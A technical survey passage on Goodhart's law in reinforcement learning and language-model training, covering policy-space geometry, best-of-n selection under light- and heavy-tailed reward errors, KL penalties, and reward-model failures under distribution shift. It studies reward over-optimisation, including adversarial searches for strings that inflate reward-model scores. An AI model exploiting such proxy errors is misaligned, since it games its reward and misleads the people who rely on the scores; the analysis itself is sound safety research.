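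This path never reaches a wall, because C's probability shrinks without reaching zero. The true return still peaks, at about 1.69, and then declines towards 1. The peak is lower than the 1.93 under steepest ascent because the policy has shifted further from B to A by the time C's probability is close to zero. C's proxy reward differs from those of the other actions by at least 7, while those of A and B differ by only 1, so C's probability becomes negligible long before B's does. The wall is best understood as the point where one source of improvement runs out. Approaching that point gradually rounds off the corner in the true-return curve but keeps its overall shape.

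This path is more closely linked to methods that people use. Müller and Cayci (2024) proved in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that as α falls, the best policies with an entropy bonus follow the same path as an idealised *natural policy gradient*, a form of gradient ascent that measures a step by how much it changes the policy's choices, as KL divergence does, rather than by plain distance. Their result also covers a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is common in training language models. It assumes *tabular* policies, which have a separate adjustable number for every action in every state. Neural networks don't fit this assumption because changing one weight affects their behaviour in many situations.

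Müller, Çayci and Montúfar (2024), in *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients*, studied a related method that measures steps by their effect on the whole occupancy measure. It also moves through the polytope, but it measures distance differently from steepest ascent. When there is only one decision, both natural gradients change each action's probability at a rate equal to that probability times the amount by which the action's reward exceeds the policy's average.

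The true return therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the two rewards under the current policy, and it peaks when that covariance reaches zero. Goodhart's law is usually described informally as a breakdown in the correlation between measure and goal, so on this path the description is literally correct. The correlation is among the actions the policy still takes, and it disappears because the policy has stopped taking the actions on which the two rewards agreed.

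Proposition 3 doesn't always carry over. Suppose the reference policy splits evenly between A and B and picks C one time in a million, and the proxy rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 10. A natural gradient first shifts probability from B to A, gaining about 0.7 in proxy reward per unit of distance. Once C becomes common, the gain rises to about 7. Karwowski and colleagues expect most algorithms to have roughly diminishing gains, which is reasonable for a policy that starts out random but much less safe for one that already strongly favours some actions.

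### How often the true return fell

Karwowski and colleagues arrived at their figure of 19.3% for falls in true reward by running the two procedures in four kinds of environment:

- Square grids with sides of 2 to 14 cells, where the policy can move in four directions or wait, and the run ends at either of two opposite corners.
- Grids with a cliff along the bottom row, where any move next to the cliff has a 50% chance of a slip over the edge.
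- Environments with 2 to 512 states, 2 to 4 actions and random transition probabilities.
- Branching trees 2 to 9 levels deep, where half of the final branches end the run and the others lead back to the root.

Rewards depended only on the state the policy reached. In most cases they were random numbers between 0 and 1 for states that end the run, and between −1 and 0 for all others. The researchers set a random share of the values to zero, then blended each pair of reward functions into ten proxies. They varied the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.99 and trained at 27 levels of optimisation pressure.

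This gave 30,400 data points. The 19.3% includes falls of any size. To compare sizes, the researchers rescaled returns so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then measured the fall from the peak to the final value. In the three-action example, the return falls by 0.93 out of a range of 7, or 0.13 on this scale. Among the runs with a fall, small falls were far more common than large ones, with frequency declining roughly exponentially as size increased. The choice between the two procedures made no clear difference.

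The grid of settings was too coarse to separate the effects of different factors, so Karwowski and colleagues ran further experiments on random environments, varying one factor at a time. The share of variance in the last column is the square of the correlation they report.

| Factor | Correlation with size of fall | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between proxy and true reward | 0.29 | 8% |
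| Sparsity of the rewards | −0.09 | 0.8% |
| Discount factor | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Number of actions | −0.06 | 0.4% |
| Determinism of the environment | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| Number of states | −0.01 | not statistically significant |

Only the angle has an effect of any size, and that effect is in the direction the geometry predicts. With closer proxies, the peak also came later, with a correlation of −0.34 between the angle and the position of the peak. But the angle explains less than 10% of the variation in the size of the fall. This is partly because a straight line fits badly when most runs have no fall. The geometric account also implies that the angle should be a weak predictor, since the same angle can go with a fall or with none, depending on the limits of the policy space.

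The other effects are tiny. As the discount factor goes from 0 to 1, the fitted average fall roughly triples, but only from 0.3% to 1.0% of the possible range. Karwowski and colleagues write that the number of actions has a surprisingly significant impact, but their regression gives an average fall of about 0.85% of the range with 2 actions and 0.70% with 16. This effect is significant only in the statistical sense that it is unlikely to be exactly zero. They conclude that determinism plays no role, though its correlation, half as large as the one for the number of actions, also passes the usual test of significance.

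Karwowski and colleagues found no trend towards more falls as the number of states grew, even when they repeated the test with larger environments. This is evidence against a fixed risk at every turn, which would produce more falls in larger environments because their paths have more turns. One possible reason for the result is that random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a random disagreement between the rewards rarely lines up with the direction in which the policy is moving.

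These experiments show that the rise and fall in true reward can occur without a neural network, a learned reward model or noisy data, since the researchers computed each policy from complete knowledge of its environment. They don't show that the limits of the policy space are the cause, because almost any explanation would predict less Goodharting with better proxies.

Two small cases show the mechanism more directly. The first has two states and two actions, so its polytope can be drawn in two dimensions. It compares two proxies, one exactly halfway between the true reward and the other. Training on the more distant proxy made the true reward fall, because the path bent at the edge of the polytope and ended in a different corner. Karwowski and colleagues describe the halfway proxy as the one at the larger angle, which can't be right. In the second case, which has three states and eight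 deterministic policies, they ran exact steepest ascent on five proxies. The angle between the direction of travel and the proxy changed abruptly each time the path met a boundary of the polytope.

### Approximation or generalisation

In the best-known objection, a comment on Karwowski and colleagues' LessWrong post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that Goodhart's law is "about generalization, not approximation". If a proxy is within ε of the true value everywhere, optimising it loses at most 2ε of true value, because the proxy can underrate the best option by at most ε and overrate the option it ranks first by at most ε. Serious failures must therefore come from proxies that aren't even roughly right in some circumstances. Wentworth's examples were a bounty on dead snakes, which led people to breed snakes, and Soviet factories that met targets for the number of nails by making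 tiny, useless ones. To him, an explanation that starts by assuming a bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward seemed to leave out what matters.

The 2ε argument is correct, but it only limits the size of a fall. In the three-action example, the proxy is wrong by at most 2, so the bound allows a loss of up to 4, and the actual fall is 0.93. An approximately correct proxy can therefore produce a Goodhart curve, though not a disaster. Wentworth's point is strongest as a claim about which falls matter.

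A co-author of the paper replied that the disagreement is about how to measure distance. The projected angle gives every state-action pair the same weight, whereas people usually judge a proxy by the situations they have seen, which come from the policies in use at the time. Two rewards can look close in those situations but be far apart by the angle, and the apparent closeness disappears as optimisation changes the policy. The co-author conceded that a uniform weighting is probably far from any distribution that would occur in practice, but defended it as the one that follows naturally from the mathematics. A small angle means that the rewards agree across most states and actions, so it already partly reflects how well the proxy generalises.

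The three-answer example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* fits this reply. Under the model's own probabilities, the proxy and true quality have a correlation of 0.88, although the projected angle is 90°. The proxy would therefore look excellent in a test on ordinary answers, but the angle correctly indicates that optimising it would cause problems.

But the same case is also evidence against using steepest ascent as a model of training. At an angle of 90°, steepest ascent predicts no early rise in true quality, which stays at 0.743 until the probability of the mediocre answer reaches zero and then falls to 0.4. If training maximises the proxy minus a KL penalty, and gradually relaxes the penalty, true quality first climbs to about 0.86. The early rise depends on how the rewards correlate when answers are weighted by the policy's own probabilities, so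 a calculation that weights all answers equally can miss it.

Another commenter raised the opposite worry, that the angle between two rewards might be small only because they agree about a vast number of situations that hardly ever arise. This can happen too. If both rewards give C −100 in the example of A, B and C, the angle shrinks from 23° to 1.5°, because both now score C far below A and B. Steepest ascent still drops C and then moves from B to A, and the true return falls from a peak of 1.995 to 1, slightly further than before. As a share of the possible range, the fall has shrunk from 13% to 1%. Whether that makes it negligible depends on whether choosing C was ever a realistic prospect. If the designers only care about policies that avoid C, the angle of 1.5° is misleadingly small.

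Wang and colleagues, like Wentworth, say that a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training, and that the proxy breaks down once the policy produces outputs unlike those it began with. This account is compatible with the geometric one. In the three-answer example, training with a KL penalty first replaces the mediocre answer with the good one, which raises both rewards. When little of the mediocre answer remains, the main way left to raise the proxy is to replace the good answer with the rare one, where the proxy is wrong. The geometry explains why the shift to the rare answer happens when it does, but not why the proxy is wrong about that answer or why the error is so large.

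### Random rewards and language models

Alex Turner, whose doctoral work included theorems about power-seeking in Markov decision processes, praised the use of occupancy measures in another comment, but said he hadn't yet read the paper and doubted that it gave the full picture. Among other things, he objected to treating the true and proxy rewards as independent random draws, an assumption he called extremely dubious. Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so under that assumption large angles and Goodharting would be the normal case.

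The experiments partly avoid the problem, because blending two random rewards gives proxies at a range of angles, including small ones. But each proxy still errs in a random direction, whereas designers tend to leave out the same kinds of thing, such as side effects, and correct the failures they notice. The figure of 19.3% could therefore be too high or too low for proxies that people write. The geometric argument applies to any pair of rewards, random or not.

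Turner also pointed out that little can be guaranteed about a policy that is optimal for an approximate reward. The best general bounds on the loss, he wrote, are around 2/(1 − γ) times the largest error in the reward of any state and action. This is Wentworth's 2ε, with the error accumulating over a whole run. With γ = 0.99 the factor is 200, but returns also grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the largest error is 0.01, returns run from 0 to 100 and the loss is at most 2. The bound is still of little use, because it depends on the largest error anywhere, including in situations no sensible policy would reach, and a learned reward model may be wildly wrong in some of those.

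Turner's remaining objection is that training a language model by reinforcement learning is probably "extremely dissimilar" from climbing directly through the space of occupancy measures, so the paper can't show that the limits of the policy space cause Goodharting there. The authors' only reply to him in the thread addressed a side issue, his doubt that one can always recover a policy from its occupancy measure. They answered that this works because their measure records actions as well as states, and he accepted that.

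Müller and Cayci's theorem narrows the gap between steepest ascent and practical methods, but only for tabular policies. Another commenter raised a further difference. A gradient in occupancy space accounts for the long-run consequences of each change, while a learner that adjusts its action probabilities from limited experience may miss them and move in a direction that looks best only locally.

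The starting point also differs. Karwowski and colleagues begin with a policy that chooses at random, in the middle of the polytope. A trained language model gives almost every possible string of words a probability close to zero, so it starts very near a huge number of the polytope's boundaries. Under exact steepest ascent, the first straight leg would end almost immediately, when the probability of one very rare and poorly scored answer reached zero. A natural gradient changes the probabilities of rare answers slowly in absolute terms, so the early part of training mostly affects the common ones. If language models improve at first because proxy and true reward agree about the answers they already give, then the early rise depends more on which answers the reference policy already favours than on the shape of the polytope.

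## How selecting for high scores selects for error

The geometry of the policy space takes the proxy's mistakes as given. A statistical explanation starts from the mistakes themselves. Write an output's proxy reward U as its true reward V plus an error X:

U = V + X

An output can score highly because it is good or because it is overrated, so selecting for high scores also selects for error (regressional Goodhart). How much true reward the selected outputs have depends mainly on how common very large errors are and whether they affect good outputs or bad ones.

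### The optimiser's curse

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the basic effect its name in decision analysis. Someone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate will on average be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average but gets 0. With 30 such options the gap is about 2.

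The average disappointment shrinks when the options really differ. If the three true values lie 1 apart, it is 0.54 and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. If they lie 3 apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original paper gave a disappointment of 0.22 for the first case, which made the curse look much milder than it is.

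The chosen option can fall short of its estimate even when choosing it did no harm. With three equal options, every choice yields 0. Taking the highest estimate is much better than choosing at random when the options' true values are 1 apart.

Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy pulls each estimate towards the value one would have expected beforehand. This corrects the forecast, but it changes the choice only if some estimates need a stronger pull than others. If all are equally reliable, the adjustment keeps their order, so the chooser takes the same option but expects less from it.

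### Normal errors give a straight line

Now apply best-of-n to outputs whose true reward and error are independent, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| n | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The expected true reward is half the proxy reward, whatever the proxy reward is. The true reward V and the error X have the same distribution, so someone who knows only their sum has no reason to attribute more of it to one than to the other.

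The same reasoning extends to unequal and related quantities, as long as V and X are jointly normal. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of X and c their covariance, which is positive if the proxy tends to overrate good outputs and negative if it tends to overrate bad ones. Then

average V at score u = u · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

This is a straight line through the origin, so raising the score moves the true reward in only one direction. The slope is positive whenever the true reward varies more than the error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives the same slope for this case under strong selection. The slope can exceed 1 if the error tends to be negative for good outputs, so that the proxy understates how good they are. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −¼, and best-of-n lowers the true reward from the second sample onwards. No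 choice of the three numbers makes the true reward rise and then fall, so the textbook form of regressional Goodhart explains shortfalls and steady harm but not the curve.

The normal case also shows that a vanishing correlation between proxy and true reward is an unreliable sign that selection is doing harm. With equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 over all outputs and about 0.30 among the top 1% by score, because scores within the top group hardly differ while the true rewards still vary a good deal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation keeps shrinking towards zero, very slowly, as selection becomes stricter. Yet the group's average true reward keeps rising, a pattern Majka and El-Mhamdi call *benign*.

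### A rare, large error

Suppose the true reward is still normally distributed and independent of the error, but the error is now 100 with probability 0.001 and zero otherwise, as if a marking program occasionally added 100 points by mistake.

| n | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 11.8 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 64.6 | 1.37 |
| 2,500 | 92.7 | 0.88 |
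| 10,000 | 101.5 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 102.5 | 2.5 |

With ten samples, there is a 99% chance that none contains the error, in which case the output with the highest proxy score is the best of the ten. With 1,000 samples, the chance that none contains the error is only 37%. In the other batches, an output with the error scores highest. It is usually the only one in the batch, and its true reward is no better than that of an output picked at random. Expected true reward peaks at about 2.29, near n = 150.

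The true reward recovers because the error is limited. A batch of 10,000 contains about ten outputs with the extra 100 points. These all have the same error, so the one with the highest score also has the highest true reward. From then on, selection works much as it did at the start but needs a thousand times as many samples. More generally, if the error can never exceed some bound B, an output with score u has a true reward of at least u − B. The true reward must therefore rise eventually if scores keep rising, but in this example it takes more than 50,000 samples to regain its earlier peak.

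Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use an exact formula that makes this kind of reasoning general. Rank all outputs by score from 0 to 1, and let q(r) be the average true reward of outputs at rank r. Best-of-n then has an average true reward of

∫ q(r) · n · rⁿ⁻¹ dr, taken from r = 0 to r = 1

The weight n · rⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near the top as n grows. At n = 64, about half the winners come from the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-n curve can't change direction more times than q does. The curve can therefore rise and then fall only if the outputs with the very highest scores are worse, on average, than those just below them. In the example, q rises up to the last thousandth, drops sharply and rises again, and the best-of-n curve does the same.

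They also show how long such a defect can stay hidden. If two proxies differ only in the top fraction δ of their ranks, their best-of-n results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of true rewards. For δ = 0.001 and n = 10, that is about 1% of the range, so someone who tests the faulty marking program with batches of ten will see almost nothing wrong.

### Which errors win in the end

If the error has no upper limit, the effect of selecting for high scores depends on the error's *tail*, meaning how fast the probability of an error shrinks as its size grows. Suppose a good output is worth 1 and a bad one is worth 0. To score 10, the good output needs an error of 9 and the bad one an error of 10. A score of 10 therefore favours the good output only to the extent that errors of 9 are more common than errors of 10.

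| Score | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 13,360 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | about 10⁴³ | 2.7 | 1.04 |

Each entry is how many times more likely the good output is than the bad one to get that score. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error has a mean of 1, and the density of the power-law error falls as 1/x⁴. With normal error, higher scores are always stronger evidence of quality. With exponential error, the evidence eventually stops getting stronger but never weakens. With power-law error, an error of 100 is nearly as common as an error of 99, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, and the quality of the selected outputs drifts back towards the average.

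El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out these cases for a true reward spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential error, the true reward plateaus, which is their weak Goodhart's law. With power-law error, it rises, falls sharply and then returns to its level without selection, which is one form of their strong law. During the fall, score and true reward are negatively correlated among the selected outputs, because power-law errors that pass a threshold overshoot it, on average, by an amount proportional to the threshold. With the error in the table, bad outputs that score above 10 average 15, while good ones average 14.5.

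El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rule of thumb for when selection can become counterproductive. If the correlation between proxy and true reward is ρ, this may happen when the fraction selected is smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1). For a correlation of 0.99, that is the top 14%. The rule assumes power-law error and a bounded true reward, so it describes the worst sort of proxy and is not a general limit. When the true reward also follows a power law, whichever of the error and the true reward has the heavier tail dominates the top scores. In one such case, selection became counterproductive only at about one output in four million.

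Their numerical results suggested that, with log-normal error, the true reward rises, falls and then rises past its first peak. They had no proof and doubted that the computation was reliable. Gui and colleagues have since proved that the average true reward eventually returns to its starting value for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors, including log-normal, if the true reward is bounded and the error is independent of it. Any second rise must therefore be temporary.

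These theorems describe the limit of infinitely many samples, which may be a poor guide to what happens at practical sample sizes. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from Student's t-distribution, which has power-law tails that become lighter as the parameter ν increases. For ν from 2.5 to 6, the true reward had started to fall by n = 512 at every level of correlation they tried. For ν = 30, it rose throughout the tested range, although in theory it must eventually fall there too. In the rare-error example, the error is bounded, so the true reward is high in the limit, but it is at its worst at 2,500 samples. A designer with a fixed number of samples therefore needs to know more than the error's tail, which determines only where the curve ends.

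### Why a KL penalty can fail

Best-of-n can raise an output's probability by at most a factor of n. Training has no such limit, which is one reason developers add a KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty may offer no protection if the error is heavy-tailed. For any such error, any target for the average proxy reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

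Their construction picks a high threshold t and raises the share of outputs scoring above t to c/t, without otherwise changing the outputs' relative probabilities. A share of c/t that gains at least t adds at least c to the average, or very nearly. If P(t) is the reference policy's own probability of exceeding t, the KL cost is approximately

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(t) )

The first factor shrinks as t grows, and the logarithm grows. Under a heavy tail the logarithm grows too slowly to keep up. For c = 10, the costs in nats are:

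| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | Power law, P(t) = 1/t³ | Exponential | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | about 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10 | about 5 million |

Under the power law, the same gain in proxy reward gets cheaper without limit as the policy concentrates on rarer and more extreme outputs. Under the exponential it never costs much less than 10 nats by this route, and under the normal the route is hopeless. (Shifting the whole normal distribution upwards is cheaper, but a gain of 10 still costs 50 nats.)

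The result carries over to language models because text generation involves no outside randomness and the reward depends only on the finished text, so for any distribution over texts, some policy produces it. If the true reward is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence can change its average only by a tiny amount. The policy then has an enormous proxy reward but almost the same average true reward as the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, and it can occur even if error and true reward are not independent.

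For light-tailed error that *is* independent of the true reward, they prove the opposite. As the penalty weakens, the average true reward of the best policy grows without limit, provided that the true reward has no upper limit itself. A short argument explains why. The policy that maximises proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(U/β), up to a constant. Since U = V + X,

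e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β)

and under independence the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. The policy's true reward is exactly what it would have been if training had used V itself with the same β. If the error is heavy-tailed, however, the average of e^(X/β) is infinite, so there is no best policy and the argument collapses.

The marking program that sometimes adds 100 points therefore produces a Goodhart curve under best-of-n, with a late fall in true reward. Under an optimised KL penalty there is no such fall, because the average true reward is 1/β and rises steadily as β falls. The independent error instead slows the early gains. After almost 7 nats the true reward has reached only 0.2, since nearly all the movement has gone into finding outputs with the extra points. Best-of-n, which responds to the order of the scores and not to their size, reaches 2.29 after about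 4 nats.

### Would training find these policies?

The theorem shows that disastrous policies exist within a small KL budget, but not that training leads to them, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. If the objective is proxy reward minus a KL penalty, they think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow without limit, in which case the true reward might grow too.

They are more worried about a fixed cap on the divergence. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary outputs, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme the exploited errors are. Once it reaches the cap, it can gain proxy reward from more extreme errors only by exploiting them less often or letting quality slip. When exploited errors supply most of the reward, letting quality slip reduces the reward less. This is a plausible account of what an ideal optimiser would do under a cap, but they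 ran no training to test it.

Training also has to sample extreme outputs before it can favour them. In the power-law example, the reference policy exceeds a score of 1,000 once in a billion outputs, while the policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from it does so once in a hundred. A learner that improves by sampling its own outputs will probably never produce the first such output unless milder errors lead to it step by step.

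Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that, for tails that shrink like e^(−t^θ), which are heavy when θ is below 1, best-of-n raises the proxy reward by at most the order of (log n)^(1/θ). Best-of-n therefore can't produce the unlimited gains at small divergence that are possible under a KL penalty. They also study a stricter penalty, the *Rényi divergence*, which is related to KL but gives more weight to large increases in an output's probability. In the power-law example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5 nats for the policy with threshold 1,000 and 18.4 for the one with threshold 1,000,000. The more extreme policy now has the larger penalty, whereas its KL penalty was close to zero.

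Zhang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, after making the rewards heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. With a KL penalty, training became unstable, and a higher proxy reward no longer reliably meant a higher score from the stronger reward model used as the true reward. Higher-order Rényi penalties gave smoother results. Gradient training can therefore have this problem when rewards are heavy-tailed. Because the researchers created the heavy tails themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often such tails arise.

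Raising scores to a power leaves their order unchanged, and best-of-n selects outputs by rank, so best-of-n would have picked the same outputs before and after. A heavy tail in the scores is instead a hazard for methods that respond to the size of a reward.

### What measurements of real tails have found

In 2024 Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used the models to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores for the random strings and Starling's scores for the Llama texts both looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for the random strings were ambiguous.

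Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed to attack language models. The best string scored only a few points above an ordinary text, and the Llama model's probability of producing it was about e^(−1340). A policy that used the string 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence from the Llama model of more than 13 nats. With the same divergence, a policy could restrict itself to the top 1 in 600,000 of its ordinary outputs. They point out that there may be better strings that the search didn't find.

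Later work also suggests that reward model scores have light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined a newer reward model's scores for answers to competition mathematics problems in nine further cases. The full set of scores was lopsided or had several peaks, but the top fifth fitted a normal curve in every case. Zhang and colleagues also say that the scores of widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts.

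This agreement calls for some caution. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) notes that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a standard model of extreme values nor checked whether their estimates stayed stable as they moved the cut-off for the tail. The usual shape parameter is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a heavy one, and near zero its standard error is about 1/√k, where k is the number of extreme scores. With 100 extreme scores the standard error is about 0.1, so an estimate of 0.1 fits a light tail about as well as a heavy one. All these studies also measure the tail of the scores, so the tail of the errors has to be inferred. And the top fifth of a sample does not reveal a defect that affects one output in a million.

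For best-of-n, the true quality of the top-scoring outputs seems more useful to measure than the shape of the scores. Gui and colleagues tried to predict where a cap on n would help, across 65 pairings of a task with a reward model. True quality predicted this very well, while the spread of the top scores did worse than chance. However, measuring true quality requires knowing which outputs are correct.

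### When the error depends on the true reward

If reward models have light-tailed errors, and light-tailed errors that are independent of true reward are harmless in the long run, then something else must explain the falls that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors are not independent of true reward, and there is now good evidence for this.

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) scored answers to mathematics problems with six reward models. If a reward model's error were independent of correctness, the scores of right and wrong answers would have the same spread and differ only in their average. Right answers scored higher on average in all 18 combinations of reward model and dataset, but wrong answers had the wider spread in 16. Pooling problems of different difficulty could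 explain some of that difference, but within single problems, wrong answers still had both the lower average and the wider spread in 71% of cases.

Wrong answers that score lower on average than right ones, but vary more in score, produce a Goodhart curve even if both sets of scores are normally distributed. Suppose half of a model's answers are right. Scores for right answers have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

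| Score | Odds that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 3.6 to 1 |
| 3.6 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 6 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 7 | 0.3 to 1 |

Best-of-2 raises accuracy from 50% to 68%, because right answers usually beat wrong ones. With enough samples the winner's score is so high that only the more variable group is likely to supply it, and accuracy falls towards zero. Yano and colleagues estimate the point at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one as

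n ≈ exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) )

which here is e⁸, or about 3,000. The square in the exponent makes the turning point extremely sensitive. Halving the difference in means would bring it forward to e², or about 7. It also explains how the condition for an eventual fall can hold for most problems while average accuracy, for most of the reward models they tested, was still rising at 8,192 samples.

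This is consistent with the straight line for normal variables, which requires V and X to be *jointly* normal. Under joint normality, the error's average can depend on the true reward, but its spread can't. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of Goodhart's law when goal and error are both light-tailed, but they prove this only for the jointly normal case. Yano and colleagues' mixture of two normals is a counterexample to the broader claim.

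Gui and colleagues prove a general version for normal errors whose spread varies with the true reward. As n grows, the selected outputs converge on the level of true reward with the noisiest scores, even if that level is worse than average. At a high score u, higher quality adds to the log-odds in proportion to u, but a wider spread adds in proportion to u², so spread matters more once u is large enough. In their simulations where worse outputs had noisier scores, strong selection could do worse than choosing at random, and one proxy that failed still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

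Selecting for high scores can also select for error when the error is unbiased. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true reward is a standard normal, outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1 have a normal error with variance 4, and all others have none. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, yet extreme scores come almost entirely from the group with errors. They put the limit of the average true reward at 0. The correct limit is 1, because high scores still favour the best outputs within that group, but their conclusion that the true reward no longer grows without limit still holds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error with mean zero and the same variance at every level of true reward, but with a heavier tail for worse outputs, so that selection drives the average true reward to minus infinity.

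Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a case that seems to reverse the usual lesson about tails. The true reward is exponential with mean 1, and large errors tend to fall on outputs whose true reward is close to zero, the lowest possible value. If η is the smallest possible error and b sets how quickly the tail thins out, the average true reward of outputs scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

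(η/m)^(b − 1)

At a threshold of 10η, this gives 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5, so the lighter tail does more harm. They call this strong Goodhart, a term they reserve for cases where the goal is driven to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang counted a return to the unselected average as strong Goodhart, but it is only weak under the newer scheme.

However, this comparison holds the threshold fixed, and fewer outputs pass it when the tail is lighter. In this model, the fraction of outputs scoring above m and their average true reward are both approximately (η/m)^(b − 1). Selecting the top one in a thousand therefore leaves an average true reward of about 0.001 whatever the value of b. When the same fraction is selected, the weight of the tail makes almost no difference, and the harm comes from the link between large errors and bad outputs.

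Selection explains why overrated outputs reach the top and why they may do so only after many samples. But selection does not make a reward model's scores noisier for wrong answers than for right ones, and Kwa and colleagues leave open why outputs with large errors should have low true reward. The statistical account therefore needs a separate explanation for the link between large errors and low true reward.

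## Why a reward model fails away from the data it was trained on

One plausible reason that large errors coincide with low true reward is that both are more likely when an answer is rare. A reward model learns from comparisons between answers that the reference policy wrote, which include few strange answers, so its scores for those are the least reliable. Strange answers also tend to be bad, because the reference policy learned from human demonstrations and usually writes something sensible. Optimisation then favours the strange answers that happen to score well, and makes them common.

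*Distribution shift* is a mismatch between the outputs a reward model was trained on and those it later scores. Training the policy changes its outputs and so creates this mismatch. A reward model that is accurate on average when optimisation starts may therefore not stay accurate for long.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why the training data leave some scores undetermined. A typical reward model turns a prompt and answer into a list of features and adds them up with learned weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model only the gap between two scores matters, so comparisons can determine the weights only in directions in which the compared answers differ. Suppose that length and informativeness, measured on the same scale, always rise together in the training answers. Three reward models that put all the weight on informativeness, all of it on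 length, or half on each then predict every human choice equally well. But for a rambling answer with a length of 10 and an informativeness of 1, they give scores of 1, 10 and 5.5. More data of the same kind would not help to choose between them. Gao and colleagues also use length as their example of this type of failure, and in other experiments they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

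### A low test error and a bad optimal policy

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can make only small errors on its training data and still lead to a policy with high regret, meaning that the policy's true return is far below that of the best one available.

| Answer | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
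|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.499 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.001 | −1 | 2 |

The proxy gives A and B their true rewards and overrates C by 3. Its mean squared error is 0.001 × 3² = 0.009, less than 4% of the variance of the true reward, and it misorders only one in 500 random pairs of answers. Yet the policy that maximises the proxy always gives C, so it earns a true reward of −1, while the reference policy averages 0.5.

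If an answer appears in the training data with probability p and the reward model misjudges its reward by M, that answer adds pM² to the model's mean squared error. A reward model can therefore meet any nonzero limit on test error and still be wrong by any amount on a sufficiently rare answer. The optimal policy picks the answer with the highest score, regardless of how rare it was in the training data.

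A low enough test error would rule this out. If every answer has a probability of at least p, a mean squared error of δ limits the error on each answer to √(δ/p), and the loss from maximising the proxy to twice that. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.2 in the example, the mean squared error would have to be 0.00001, which is 900 times lower than the actual value. For a language model, the required error would be too small for any test set to measure, because some strings are extremely improbable. Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring strings and found one with a probability of about e^(−1340).

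### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy by picturing typical behaviour and finding a reward that tracks the goal there. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive in the usual way. A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. This definition excludes perverse proxies such as the negative of the true reward, but it allows the two rewards to differ by any amount in situations the reference policy rarely reaches.

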